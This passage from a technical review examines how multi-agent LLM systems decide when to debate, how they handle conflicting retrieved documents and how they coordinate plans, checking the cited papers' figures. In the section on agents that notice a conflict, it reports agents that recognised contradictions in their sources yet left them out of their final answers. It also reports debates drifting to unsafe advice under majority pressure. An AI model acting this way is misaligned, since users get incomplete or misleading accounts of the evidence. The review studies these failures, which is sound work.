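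*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement as an explicit assumption: the chance of a right answer never rises as the measured uncertainty rises. Its system, LASE, measures uncertainty only on the tokens that contain the answer. It triggers a debate if the least likely of these tokens falls below a set probability, or if the model's probabilities at any of them are too widely spread. In the example of the 100-token response, this would catch the doubtful token that the average hides. A leader agent then consults one other agent at a time, first a critic and then a supporter, and stops as soon as it is no longer uncertain.

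They also prove a lower limit on what such a gate gains:

accuracy with the gate ≥ accuracy of the leader alone + P(unsure) · ρ · δ

Here P(unsure) is how often the gate opens, ρ is the chance that a consulted agent offers a correct lead, and δ is how much such a lead raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. But the proof assumes that talking does no harm on average when no consulted agent has a correct lead, which rules out much of the harm the gate is meant to prevent. The guarantee also compares the system only with its own leader, so it doesn't show that selective debate beats a majority vote.

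### Predicting errors from an agent's argument with itself

Fan and colleagues built iMAD on the idea that the text of an answer shows doubts that its confidence score doesn't reflect. One agent answers and explains its reasoning, then must argue for a different answer. Finally, it chooses between the two and states its confidence in each. If the two arguments are about equally strong, a debate may be worthwhile.

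Software turns this text into 41 numerical features. They include the length and type of the question (whether it starts with "why", for example), its readability and grammatical complexity, and counts of nouns, verbs and adjectives. They also include the stated confidence scores and counts of hedges such as "maybe", words of certainty such as "definitely", and words of contrast such as "however". A classifier, which is a small neural network, takes all 41 features and produces a score p between 0 and 1. A debate opens if p is below 0.7. Features from the self-critique had some of the largest effects on the classifier.

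The training method penalises some mistakes more than others. The main part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

−(1 − p)² ln p if the agent's answer was right

−2p² ln(1 − p) if it was wrong

A wrong answer with a score of 0.9 adds 3.7 to the loss, and a right answer with a score of 0.1 adds half as much. A wrong answer with a score of 0.2 adds only 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on wrong answers that the gate would let through. Another term, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into 15 groups by score and penalises any gap between a group's average score and the share of its answers that were right.

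A third term in the loss uses a second output of the network, u, which is meant to measure hesitation in the text. It adds u² when a wrong answer scores above 0.7, and (1 − u)² when a right answer scores below 0.7. The stated aim is to punish overconfidence, but as printed, the penalty for a confidently wrong answer is smallest when u is zero, so it would train the network to output zero in those cases. This may be a misprint. In a test on questions about pictures, the system scored 81.3% with the full loss and 79.7% without this term.

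The training examples came from PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and GQA (questions about pictures), neither of which appears in the evaluation. Each label records whether the single agent was right, so the classifier learns to predict errors rather than whether a debate would fix them. Fan and colleagues also tried labels that recorded whether debate fixed the error, with poor results. Debate repaired only 6% to 9% of the training examples, and whether it repaired a given example varied from run to run, so nearly identical texts could receive opposite labels.

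Even so, the gate was good at telling repairable errors from the rest. On MedQA it opened a debate on 60% of the errors that debate would repair and on only 9% of those it wouldn't, perhaps because agents rarely hedge when they are thoroughly mistaken. These are the main results with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| % correct (tokens per question) | MedQA | GSM8K | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.6 (653) | 71.3 (618) | 88.3 (1,945) |
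| Majority vote over five answers | 77.3 (3,482) | 74.5 (3,622) | 89.2 (11,031) |
| Debate on every question | 81.9 (4,034) | 76.4 (3,446) | 89.8 (7,803) |
| Confidence threshold of 0.8 | 79.2 (1,161) | 72.6 (812) | 88.1 (2,344) |
| iMAD | 82.0 (1,300) | 84.8 (1,025) | 90.3 (2,601) |

The large gain on GSM8K came mostly from debates that iMAD skipped. Debating every question changed 14.0% of answers from right to wrong. iMAD avoided most of those debates and reduced the figure to 2.7%. However, it also skipped debates that would have corrected wrong answers, on 4.8% of MedQA questions and 2.9% of GSM8K questions.

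The majority vote used about three to four times as many tokens as iMAD in these tests and still did worse, so giving both the same number of tokens should widen the gap. But the default temperature was again 0, which could explain why five votes did so little better than one answer.

Fan and colleagues also report that up to 95.9% of the gate's decisions were beneficial. That figure comes from OKVQA, where debate corrects only 4.9% of answers, so a gate that never opened would be right 95.1% of the time. The gate's advantage is larger on GSM8K, where 91.4% of its decisions were beneficial, compared with 80.9% for a gate that never opened.

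iMAD's reported token savings call for some caution. On GSM8K, it used an average of 203 tokens per question, the same as the single agent, even though it also generated a self-critique for every question and opened a debate on 22% of them. With GPT-5 nano on MedQA, iMAD used 562 more tokens per question than the single agent. Given the average number of tokens in a debate with that model, this is enough to debate about 1% of questions, yet accuracy rose by 3.9 points. Either the debates that iMAD opened were unusually short and the self-critique itself improved answers, or the token counts are incomplete. Skipping most debates must save many tokens, but perhaps less than the 92% reported in the abstract.

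### Comparing agents and checking their confidence

Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SELENE*, describe a gate developed at Amazon that uses both kinds of evidence, differences between agents and doubts within them. Several agents first answer a yes-or-no question with their reasoning and a confidence score cᵢ. The software converts each response into a list of numbers Eᵢ that represents its meaning, and computes

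D = average over pairs of agents of [1 − cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)]

M = average over agents of |cᵢ − σ(ℓᵢ)|

D is large when the responses point in different directions. Since it also reflects the reasoning, it can be high even if all the answers match, a case that ReConcile's check does not cover. M compares the confidence an agent states with the probability the model assigned to its answer, where ℓᵢ is the logarithm of that probability and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A debate opens if D or M exceeds its threshold.

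When asked whether penguins can fly, two agents said yes with over 0.9 confidence and one said no. D was 0.48 and M was 0.42, so a debate opened, and the agents settled on no. When asked whether Everest is the highest mountain, all the agents agreed. D was 0.03 and M was 0.05, and no debate followed.

The formula for M doesn't fit the Everest example. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so σ(ℓᵢ) is never above 0.5. An agent that is rightly certain about Everest and says so would get an M of about 0.5 and trigger a debate. The software presumably used a different conversion. The design itself also has a gap. If all the agents agree and report low confidence that matches their low probabilities, D and M are both small and the gate skips the debate, whereas the threshold used by Eo and colleagues would open one.

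Once a debate has started, it runs for at most about three rounds and stops early when D no longer falls. A judge then scores each final answer against three reworded or partial versions of the evidence. These scores are supposed to count for more when they are consistent:

Sᵢ = Σₖ sᵢₖ e^(−Vᵢ) / Σₖ e^(−Vᵢ)

Here sᵢₖ is the score of answer i with version k, and Vᵢ is the variance of that answer's scores. Vᵢ is the same for all three versions, so it cancels, and Sᵢ as printed is the unweighted average of the three scores. In the published example, on whether Galileo invented the telescope, the right answer wins because its average score is higher. Using three versions may well make the judge more reliable.

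The main tests used GPT-4 Turbo on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CosmosQA (everyday cause and effect) and a private set of 20,000 shopping questions. Verma and colleagues compare their system with CFMAD, an existing method that debates every question:

| | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|
| SELENE, % correct | 84.9 | 75.5 |
| CFMAD, % correct | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| Majority vote over repeated answers, % correct | 80.8 | 70.0 |
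| Debates skipped (%) | 58 | 43 |
| Accuracy on skipped questions (%) | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| Cost with the gate alone, relative to one agent | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Cost of CFMAD, relative to one agent | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The paper gives neither the number of votes nor the compute they used, so it doesn't show how the gate compares with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. The gated system's compute use is also hard to explain, because the penguin example has three agents, and three responses should take about three times as much compute as one even if no debate follows.

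On BoolQ, the system got 18% of the questions it skipped debating wrong, a higher error rate than for all questions together. These should have been the easy ones, since the agents agreed and seemed well calibrated. Agreement and matching confidence were therefore a poor sign that an answer was right.

### Deciding when to stop

Disagreement can also control a debate that is already under way. In MACI, the system described in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025), two agents always debate, and a moderator decides how combative they should be and when to stop. Each agent assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The moderator measures how far the two agents' probabilities differ, how much of the cited evidence they share, and how relevant that evidence is. It also tracks how well they argue, as scored by a separate language model.

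At first the moderator has the agents challenge each other hard. As progress slows, it tells them to build on points of agreement and accepts only better evidence. It ends the debate once the evidence is good enough and several rounds in a row have done little to reduce either the agents' remaining uncertainty or their remaining disagreement. A debate can therefore end without agreement.

In a case of high fever, rash and pain behind the eyes, GPT-4o began with dengue at 60% and chikungunya at 25%, while Gemini gave 60% to "viral infection". Their disagreement measured 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because Gemini's answer was less specific, since dengue is a viral infection. After a round of challenges, Gemini moved to dengue at 50%, and disagreement fell to 0.37. In the third round, both agents put dengue, the correct diagnosis, at 60%, and disagreement fell to 0.02. The debate ended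 straight after this drop, the largest of the debate, so in this case the moderator seems to have responded more to agreement than to a lack of progress.

On 1,500 such cases, MACI named the right disease first in 77.8%, using 18,400 tokens per case. A majority vote over 20 answers scored 73.9% with 92,300 tokens, about five times as many. The task was unusually difficult for voting because the models could write any diagnosis, and votes for "dengue" and "viral infection" were counted separately. When the models chose from a list of 30 diseases, accuracy was 95% to 97%. Chang and Chang write that a majority vote usually suffices for questions with up to five options, and most tests of the gates above used such questions. They measured what several parts of MACI contributed by removing them, but they did not test the stopping rule this way.

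*HCP-MAD* (2026) uses only the answers of two debating agents to decide whether they should go another round. If they agree, the debate ends. If both keep their answers, it treats the debate as deadlocked. It also stops the debate if they keep swapping answers, since more rounds would be pointless. In either case, it passes the question to a further stage. This check is simpler than MACI's, which needs probabilities, cited evidence and a capable judge.

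### Letting a listener interrupt

Even in a well-timed debate, an agent can usually finish a long message built on an error in its first sentence. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) reveals each message one sentence at a time. After every sentence, each listener chooses to listen or interrupt and rates its urgency from 0 to 9. The most urgent interrupter speaks next, and the rest of the original message is discarded. Listeners are told to rate their urgency higher if they can correct an error, if little of the shared budget remains, or if they disagree with the apparent majority. The listeners themselves detect the conflict, which determines who speaks. The debate ends with a vote after 500 tokens of public speech.

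The experiment used three copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which the model wavered between right and wrong answers. The researchers chose the starting answers, so every version of the debate began from the same position:

| Final vote, % correct | Two agents wrong at the start | One agent wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speaking order | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| Most urgent speaks next, no interruptions | 43.7 | 73.8 |
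| Interruptions allowed | 49.5 | 79.2 |

Interruptions helped in both settings. The fixed order was at a disadvantage because an agent with a wrong answer always spoke first. The second row is the fairer comparison, and interruptions scored between 5 and 6 points higher than it.

When only one agent was wrong at the start, an immediate vote would have been right every time, so even the best debate lost about a fifth of those answers. When two were wrong, a vote would almost always have failed, and debate rescued about half. Whether to talk therefore depends on how often the majority starts out right. If that share is q, debate with interruptions beats an immediate vote when

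0.792q + 0.495(1 − q) > q, which means q < 0.70

With a fixed speaking order, the limit is only 0.54, so better turn-taking widens the range of disagreements worth debating, at least for this small model.

An interruption changed a listener's answer from wrong to right about twice as often as the reverse, in 15.2% of cases against 7.1% when two agents started out wrong. After about 300 tokens of debate, however, interrupters with a wrong answer were more successful at converting listeners than those with the right one. The urgency ratings are also uncalibrated, so an agent that is confidently wrong can interrupt as easily as one that has spotted an error. The 500-token limit covers only public speech, but every listener also writes a private assessment after each sentence, and the paper doesn't compare the computation this takes with that of the other two versions.

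## Agents that argue over conflicting documents

Agents that read conflicting documents may give different answers even when each reports its own document correctly. A gate that compares answers can therefore be wrong to treat a difference as a sign that at least one agent has made a mistake. The usual setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the web or another collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The search may return an outdated page, a false one, or a page about someone else with the same name.

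Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) point out in *(D)RAGged Into a Conflict* that conflicts between retrieved sources have different causes and call for different responses. The debate system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, by Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), has to handle conflicts caused by ambiguous questions and by misinformation at the same time.

### One agent per document

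The system is called MADAM-RAG, short for multi-agent debate for ambiguity and misinformation in RAG. It gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, and all the agents run on the same model. In the first round, agent i sees only the question q and its document dᵢ, and writes an answer with an explanation. An aggregator, which is also a language model, reads all the responses and writes a combined answer y and an explanation e. From the second round on, every agent also receives the aggregator's latest output and may revise its answer:

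first round: rᵢ(1) = agent(q, dᵢ)

later rounds: rᵢ(t) = agent(q, dᵢ, y(t − 1), e(t − 1))

The debate ends when every agent keeps its answer from the previous round, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last answer is the final one.

This rule stops the debate once the answers stop changing, so the agents may still disagree when it ends. ReConcile would continue the discussion in that case, and HCP-MAD would treat the disagreement as a deadlock.

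Conflict doesn't trigger the debate either. Agents that all give the same answer at first still need a second round to confirm that none of them has changed it. With an average of 5.5 documents per question, two rounds take about 13 model calls and three take about 20.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt the system and found that the published code differs from the original paper's description. In the code, the agents see each other's raw answers instead of the aggregator's summary, so they respond to one another directly.

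### Two Michael Jordans and a false birth year

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of when Michael Jordan was born. The search returns four documents:

| Document | Content | Agent's answer | In the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael Jeffrey Jordan, basketball player, born 17 February 1963 | 1963 | Yes |
| 2 | Michael Irwin Jordan, professor at Berkeley, born 25 February 1956 | 1956 | Yes |
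| 3 | Michael Jeffrey Jordan, born 17 February 1998 | 1998 | No |
| 4 | Jordan's college championship in 1982 and move to the Chicago Bulls in 1984 | Unknown | – |

Documents 1 and 2 give different years, but they describe different people, so both can be right. A good answer lists each year with the Jordan it belongs to. If the agent with the basketball player's document persuaded the agent with the professor's document to drop 1956, the group would be closer to a consensus, but its answer would be worse.

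Documents 1 and 3 describe the same man but give different birth years, 1963 and 1998, so they can't both be right. The system needs a reason to reject 1998 rather than 1963. The model answer that Wang and colleagues wrote for the aggregator's prompt rejects 1998 because it contradicts the correct information from agent 1, but the same argument could equally be used to reject 1963. Document 4 provides a better reason, since a man who won a college championship in 1982 wasn't born in 1998. Agent 4 didn't give a birth year, but its explanation included both career dates, so the aggregator had the information it needed to rule out 1998.

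The example is also easy because, even without the documents, a language model can probably give the basketball player's date of birth. If the person were obscure and document 4 were missing, the system would have two conflicting documents and no basis for choosing between them. It should then report that its sources disagree, but the aggregator's instructions only allow it to give all the correct answers, or "unknown" if there are none.

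### A dataset that mixes ambiguity, misinformation and noise

Existing tests mostly covered one cause of conflict at a time. AmbigDocs has questions about names shared by several people or things, and a system has to find every valid answer. The part of FaithEval that Wang and colleagues used has one right answer per question and documents that contradict it.

Their own dataset, RAMDocs, combines the problems in 500 questions taken from AmbigDocs. For each question, they sampled one to three correct answers and searched the web for passages of up to 100 words containing each answer, keeping one to three passages per answer. They also included up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages and up to two passages of misinformation, which they made by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one.

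A question has 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a correct answer, 0.6 support a wrong one and 1.1 are noise, so at least roughly two in five questions contain no misinformation. Ambiguity is much more common. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that 400 of the 500 questions have more than one correct answer. They also note that the released files list a correct document first for 476 questions, which helps any system that favours documents at the top of the list.

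A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no wrong one. Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with a model that is given no documents, a model that is given all of them in one prompt, and an earlier method called Astute RAG. In Astute RAG, the model writes out information from its training that relates to the question, groups this information and the retrieved documents by whether they agree, and answers from the groups it rates as reliable.

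| % correct | No documents | All in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, FaithEval | 26.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AmbigDocs | 4.3 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, RAMDocs | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, FaithEval | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, AmbigDocs | 1.8 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, RAMDocs | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
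| GPT-4o-mini, FaithEval | 31.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AmbigDocs | 1.0 | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RAMDocs | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG has the best score in every row, but its lead is smallest on RAMDocs, the test closest to a real search. With Llama, its lead over a single prompt is 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, which could be chance. With Qwen, the lead is 5.8 points, or 29 questions, which is less likely to be chance. The GPT-4o-mini scores must come from a different sample, because 2.5% of 500 is not a whole number of questions. If that sample was 200 questions, which would fit the rounding of the scores, MADAM-RAG's lead on RAMDocs with GPT-4o-mini is six questions.

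In the comparison, MADAM-RAG also made 13 to 20 model calls for every call the single-prompt baseline made, and Wang and colleagues did not test the baseline with repeated attempts. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle several conflicting documents in one prompt much better.

### How much the debate adds

To separate the parts of the method, Wang and colleagues ran it with Llama for one, two or three rounds, with and without the aggregator. Without it, the software simply joins the agents' responses together. These are the scores on FaithEval:

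| % correct on FaithEval | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without aggregator | 3.0 | 24.1 |
| With aggregator | 37.8 | 43.1 |

The figures without the aggregator follow from the gains the paper reports. Its text gives the first figure as 30.0, which doesn't fit those gains and is probably a misprint.

MADAM-RAG's first round involves no debate, because no agent has seen another's answer. With the aggregator, that round alone scores 10.5 points higher than putting all the documents in one prompt, and two more rounds add 5.3 points. So about two thirds of MADAM-RAG's advantage on this test comes from reading the documents separately and merging the answers once.

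On RAMDocs, the later rounds had even less effect. The share of listed answers that were correct rose from 67.4% to 68.5% in the second round and 68.6% in the third, while the share of correct answers that the system listed fell slightly. The debate made the system a little more cautious, but nearly a third of the answers it listed were still wrong.

Judging documents on more than relevance did not improve accuracy on RAMDocs either. Lee and colleagues had the small model Mistral 7B answer each question from three documents. It scored 16.4% with the first three on the list and 19.2% when it chose three after rating each document's relevance. Adding one assessor for consistency and another for conflicts between documents lowered the score to 18.6%. The conflict assessor favoured recent claims and claims with majority support, which is a poor rule when the minority document describes a different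 person. The 0.6-point drop is only three questions, however, and the study did not test a full debate.

*To Isolate or to Score?* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) shows more clearly what separate reading can do without discussion. On a set of questions with contradictory documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.9% when it read the documents together. It scored 50.6% when it answered from randomly chosen documents one at a time and software took the most common answer. Having three agents score the documents first added nothing for Llama but raised Mistral 7B from 24.5% to 43.5%. Qwen3 8B, which already scored 60.8% with the documents together, dropped to 58.6%. Separate reading therefore seems to help models that have trouble reading several documents at once. A vote also returns only one answer, so it would not work for the example of the two Michael Jordans.

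Preserving several answers can cause errors when a question has only one correct answer. Korn ran the rebuilt system with GPT-5-mini on 921 factual questions, with ten documents each and no planted misinformation. It answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 92.0% for the same model with all ten documents in one prompt. It hedged between answers on 29.6% of the questions and gave no answer on another 11.7%. Korn warns that differences from the original implementation may have contributed to the result. But an agent can also guess when its document doesn't contain the answer, and an aggregator looking for ambiguity may treat that guess as a second valid answer.

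### Why counting documents does not settle it

Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each answer. In one test, they took 200 questions with two correct answers and gave one answer a single supporting document and the other between one and three. As the imbalance grew, the model that received all the documents in one prompt did up to 8% worse, because it tended to drop the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but by less.

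In another test, Wang and colleagues provided one document supporting each of two correct answers and added one to three documents supporting a wrong answer. The scores of both baselines fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG still scored higher than both, but its score also fell.

The tests show why no rule based on the number of documents supporting each answer can work. A lone document may describe the less famous of two people, contain the only false answer in the set, or, in the misinformation test, be the only one that is true.

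RAMDocs contains few clues about which source to trust. A false passage is genuine web text with one detail changed, so it looks as reliable as the original. If three such passages agree on a wrong answer and one gives the right answer, a careful reader with no other information would probably believe the three. The agents could do better if they already knew the fact or could search for more sources, but MADAM-RAG gives them no way to search. Discussion may therefore be unable to fix some of the remaining errors.

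Discussion can lead a system away from what the documents support. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept conflicting documents fixed and changed only the social setting of a debate, for example by giving the side with unsafe advice a majority. The share of debates that adopted the unsafe advice rose from 0% to as much as 100%. It stayed at or below 2% when the judge first reached a decision from the documents and then read the debate without the speakers' names and titles. MADAM-RAG's aggregator can't take this precaution because it receives the agents' responses but not the documents.

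### Letting software find the conflict

*X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) replaced the debate with a mechanical check. An agent extracts one candidate answer from each document, and a program groups the answers that match. The system gives the answer if there is one group, lists the answers and reports a conflict if there are several, and declines to answer if there are none. This handles the case left unresolved in the Jordan example, where two sources might contradict each other with no basis for choosing between them.

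Using Qwen2.5 7B, X-MADAM-RAG correctly answered 96.7% of 300 examples derived from RAMDocs, compared with 87.0% for a single prompt containing all the evidence. The evidence was in Chinese, English or both. But a simple program without a language model scored 100%, because the documents stated their answers in fixed phrases. On 100 examples without those phrases, X-MADAM-RAG fell to 30.0%, while the single prompt scored 65.0%.

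When Kang and colleagues supplied the correct answer from each document, the same grouping program scored 100% on both versions, so the earlier errors came from extracting the answers. If an agent fails to find the answer in one of two contradictory documents, the program receives only one candidate and reports no conflict.

### Agents that notice a conflict and don't mention it

When each agent is given one document, a contradiction between documents becomes a disagreement between agents. An agent that does its own research reads many documents, and the other agents learn of a contradiction only if it reports one. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents report contradictions, testing five combinations of a model and agent software, each working alone.

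The researchers created conflicts in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked an agent a factual question without documents, once in open form and once as multiple choice. If it gave the same answer both times, they treated that answer as its belief. The agent then received the question again with two contradictory passages, one of which supported its belief. In the control condition, the two passages agreed.

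The second version used only difficult research tasks on which the model gave a wrong answer from memory and stood by it when asked again. The agent might or might not find evidence against its belief as it searched, so some of these "conflict" tasks may have contained no conflict that it could have noticed.

A judge model read each agent's intermediate work and decided whether it had named a specific contradiction or missing fact. The judge then read only the final message. Sun and colleagues computed a disclosure rate, which they call Escalate:

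disclosure rate = wrong final answers that name a specific conflict ÷ all wrong final answers on conflict questions

The message has to name an alternative answer or state what disagrees with what. A general remark that the answer may be wrong doesn't count.

The widest gap between recognising and disclosing conflicts came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches. It scored 90 out of 100 for recognising conflicts on a measure that also penalises false alarms, so it must have flagged at least 82% of the conflict questions. Yet it didn't disclose a conflict in any of its roughly 50 wrong answers. OpenHands, another agent program, running GPT-5, had a recognition score and a disclosure rate of zero on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants.

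Part of the gap may come from the judge's instructions, which count naming a missing fact as recognition but list only contradictions and alternative answers as disclosure. An agent that noticed it couldn't find a date and told the user could get credit for recognition but not for disclosure. The judge also matched the majority of three human annotators on only 70% of the recognition cases and 72% of the disclosure cases in a deliberately difficult sample.

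When the contradictory passages came with the question, the rate at which models disclosed the contradiction ranged from 3.3% for GPT-5 to 68.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. GPT-5's accuracy was 3.2% on these questions and 58.4% when the passages were consistent. Picking a passage at random should score far higher than 3.2%, so a response probably had to include both answers to count as correct, as the instructions for the study's correctness judge require. If so, most of the "wrong" answers came from agents that chose one side without mentioning the other.

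Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' prompts, asking them to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion and to state any remaining conflict in the final answer. On MoNaCo, whose questions require evidence from dozens of documents, disclosure rose sharply and accuracy fell:

| MoNaCo, conflict questions (%) | Disclosure, usual prompt | Disclosure, added paragraph | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, added paragraph |
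|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6 | 60.7 | 30.1 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9 | 60.8 | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5 9B | 16.7 | 44.9 | 26.9 | 25.9 |

A designer could have agents start a discussion whenever one of them reports a conflict in its sources. With the usual prompt, Claude Code would report no conflict in 86% of the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases where discussion could help. The added paragraph would cut this to 39%. The loss of accuracy would matter less than for a lone agent, since discussion might make up for it. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The study gives disclosure rates only for conflict questions, so it doesn't show how often the agents would start discussions unnecessarily. Newer models may also behave differently.

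Claude Code recognised far more on BrowseComp than it disclosed, so the designer could instead have a separate program read the agents' intermediate work and start the discussion. The designer could also divide the documents among agents, as MADAM-RAG does, and compare their answers. This requires a model call for every document and depends on accurate extraction.

Dividing the documents among agents can still leave conflicts between a document and an agent's own memory hidden. An agent whose document gives 1998 as Michael Jordan's birth year may remember 1963 and answer 1963, so the group never learns that the document gave a different year. Here the answer improves, but if the document were a recent correction and the agent's memory out of date, leaving out the document's answer would keep the only correct answer out of the discussion.

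## Teams that talk when their plans or their code collide

Agents working on a task together can clash in their actions as well as their statements. Two household robots may search the same room, two robot arms may collide, and two programmers may make changes that work separately but break the program when combined. Talking helps most before anyone acts, so a system needs to detect clashes early. It can ask a model to predict them or run a check outside the models, such as a geometric calculation or a set of software tests.

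### CoBel-World: messages about predicted clashes

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoBel-World, a system for agents that share simulated household work. In one of its benchmarks, TDW-MAT, two agents carry ten objects from various rooms to a bed. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, so it has to guess what its partner knows and will do next. It sends a message only if it foresees serious trouble.

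The agents record their beliefs as short statements. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, Alice records

Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana

If Bob then reports finding an apple in the bedroom, Alice also records what Bob knows:

Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom

Before the work starts, Alice proposes templates for these statements, Bob reviews them and Alice revises them, so this first exchange follows a schedule. Other software can read the result, as it can CORE's list of beliefs, but a language model writes the entries and can get them wrong. In one failure, Alice told Bob that it would keep exploring the office and carry objects to the bed, and Bob wrongly recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office.

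Wang and colleagues model the updating on a Bayesian filter, which gives every possible state of the house a probability and revises it after each action a and observation o:

new probability of s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × old probability of s

The sum predicts how the action changes the house, and the first factor gives more weight to states that fit the observation. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the office, and Alice searches half of the kitchen without finding it. She would have missed an apple in the kitchen half the time, so the probability that it is there falls from 1/2 to 1/3. CoBel-World records that Alice has explored part of the kitchen, then prompts the language model to say where the remaining objects might be, without computing a probability. It borrows only the filter's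 alternation between updating and predicting.

To make the prediction, the model plans the agent's own next actions, then takes the partner's position and writes three plans the partner might follow. Another prompt has the model compare the two agents' plans and beliefs, checking whether the plans conflict in actions or places and whether one agent lacks important information that the other has. The prompt's instructions are to answer yes only if the model expects "heavy miscoordination" and to tolerate smaller differences. If the model answers yes, it lists the facts the partner lacks and writes a message containing them and the agent's plan.

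In an example from the second benchmark, C-WAH, Bob predicts that Alice may come to explore the room Bob is already in. Bob tells Alice what it knows and what it plans to do, so that Alice can plan around that. Bob doesn't ask for anything, and Alice doesn't need to reply. If Bob's prediction is wrong, the message wastes one of the task's 250 time steps. If Bob fails to predict a real clash, both agents may search the same room.

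Wang and colleagues compare CoBel-World with two other systems. In CoELA, agents write messages step by step as a fixed part of planning. In CaPo, certain events start a discussion of several rounds. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT: objects delivered (%) | 80.7 | 79.4 | 85.1 |
| TDW-MAT: message tokens | 2,512 | 4,433 | 901 |
| C-WAH, full information about the current room: steps needed | 60.5 | 59.9 | 52.3 |
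| C-WAH, full information about the current room: message tokens | 993 | 11,324 | 314 |
| C-WAH, camera images: steps needed | 99.0 | 98.7 | 71.3 |
| C-WAH, camera images: message tokens | 931 | 7,099 | 290 |

CaPo also uses events to trigger discussion, but these discussions can be long and fail to improve the plan. CoBel-World's gain over CoELA on TDW-MAT was larger with DeepSeek V3.2, where CoBel-World delivered 79.7% of the objects and CoELA delivered 62.9%. But two rule-based agents without a language model delivered 75.8%, so part of that gain reflects how poorly the baselines performed.

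CoBel-World reports 64% to 79% fewer communication tokens in its abstract, but its full results work out to 61% to 84% fewer than CoELA, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures apparently leave out the calls that update beliefs, predict plans and check for conflicts. An agent makes those calls even when it sends no message, so CoBel-World may use more computation than CoELA in total. The savings matter most when messages themselves use up a limited resource, such as time steps.

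On C-WAH, the complete system needed 52 steps. It needed 55 when the agents kept their beliefs in ordinary prose, and 68 without belief updating and prediction, which is worse than CoELA. Belief modelling helped, but the last test removed both the trigger for messages and the agents' ability to anticipate their partner. Better plans may therefore explain more of the gain than better-timed messages. Wang and colleagues did not test agents that model beliefs in the same way but send a message at every step, which would separate the two effects.

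They also don't report how often the predicted clashes were real. The same model writes the beliefs, predicts the plans and judges whether they conflict, so one mistake can carry through all three steps. A correct belief also doesn't guarantee a sensible action. In another failure, Alice correctly believed Bob was in the office and went there anyway.

### RoCo: a collision check that reopens the discussion

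*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) uses a detector that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. GPT-4 speaks for each of several robots, which differ in what they can see and reach. The robots discuss what to do before every action, so the first discussion is scheduled. Once all of them have spoken, any robot can end the discussion by proposing a plan for the whole group.

Software then checks, in order, that it can read the plan, that the actions follow the task's rules and are within each robot's abilities, that each arm can reach its target, and that the arms would not collide. For some tasks it also checks the points along each arm's path. If a check fails, the software adds the reason to every robot's prompt and starts another discussion. After a set number of failed attempts, the turn ends without any movement.

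Only some of these failures are conflicts between agents. An unreadable plan or an object out of reach may be one robot's mistake, whereas in a collision each arm's movement might be fine if the other stayed still. Mandi and colleagues tested the value of the feedback by withholding the reasons for a rejection:

| Task | Overlap between the robots' workspaces | Success with reasons (%) | Success without reasons (%) |
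|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cubes | Low | 93 | 53 |
| Make a sandwich | Low | 80 | 35 |
| Pack groceries | Medium | 44 | 35 |
| Sweep the floor | Medium | 95 | 95 |
| Arrange a cabinet | High | 75 | 70 |
| Move a rope | High | 65 | 45 |

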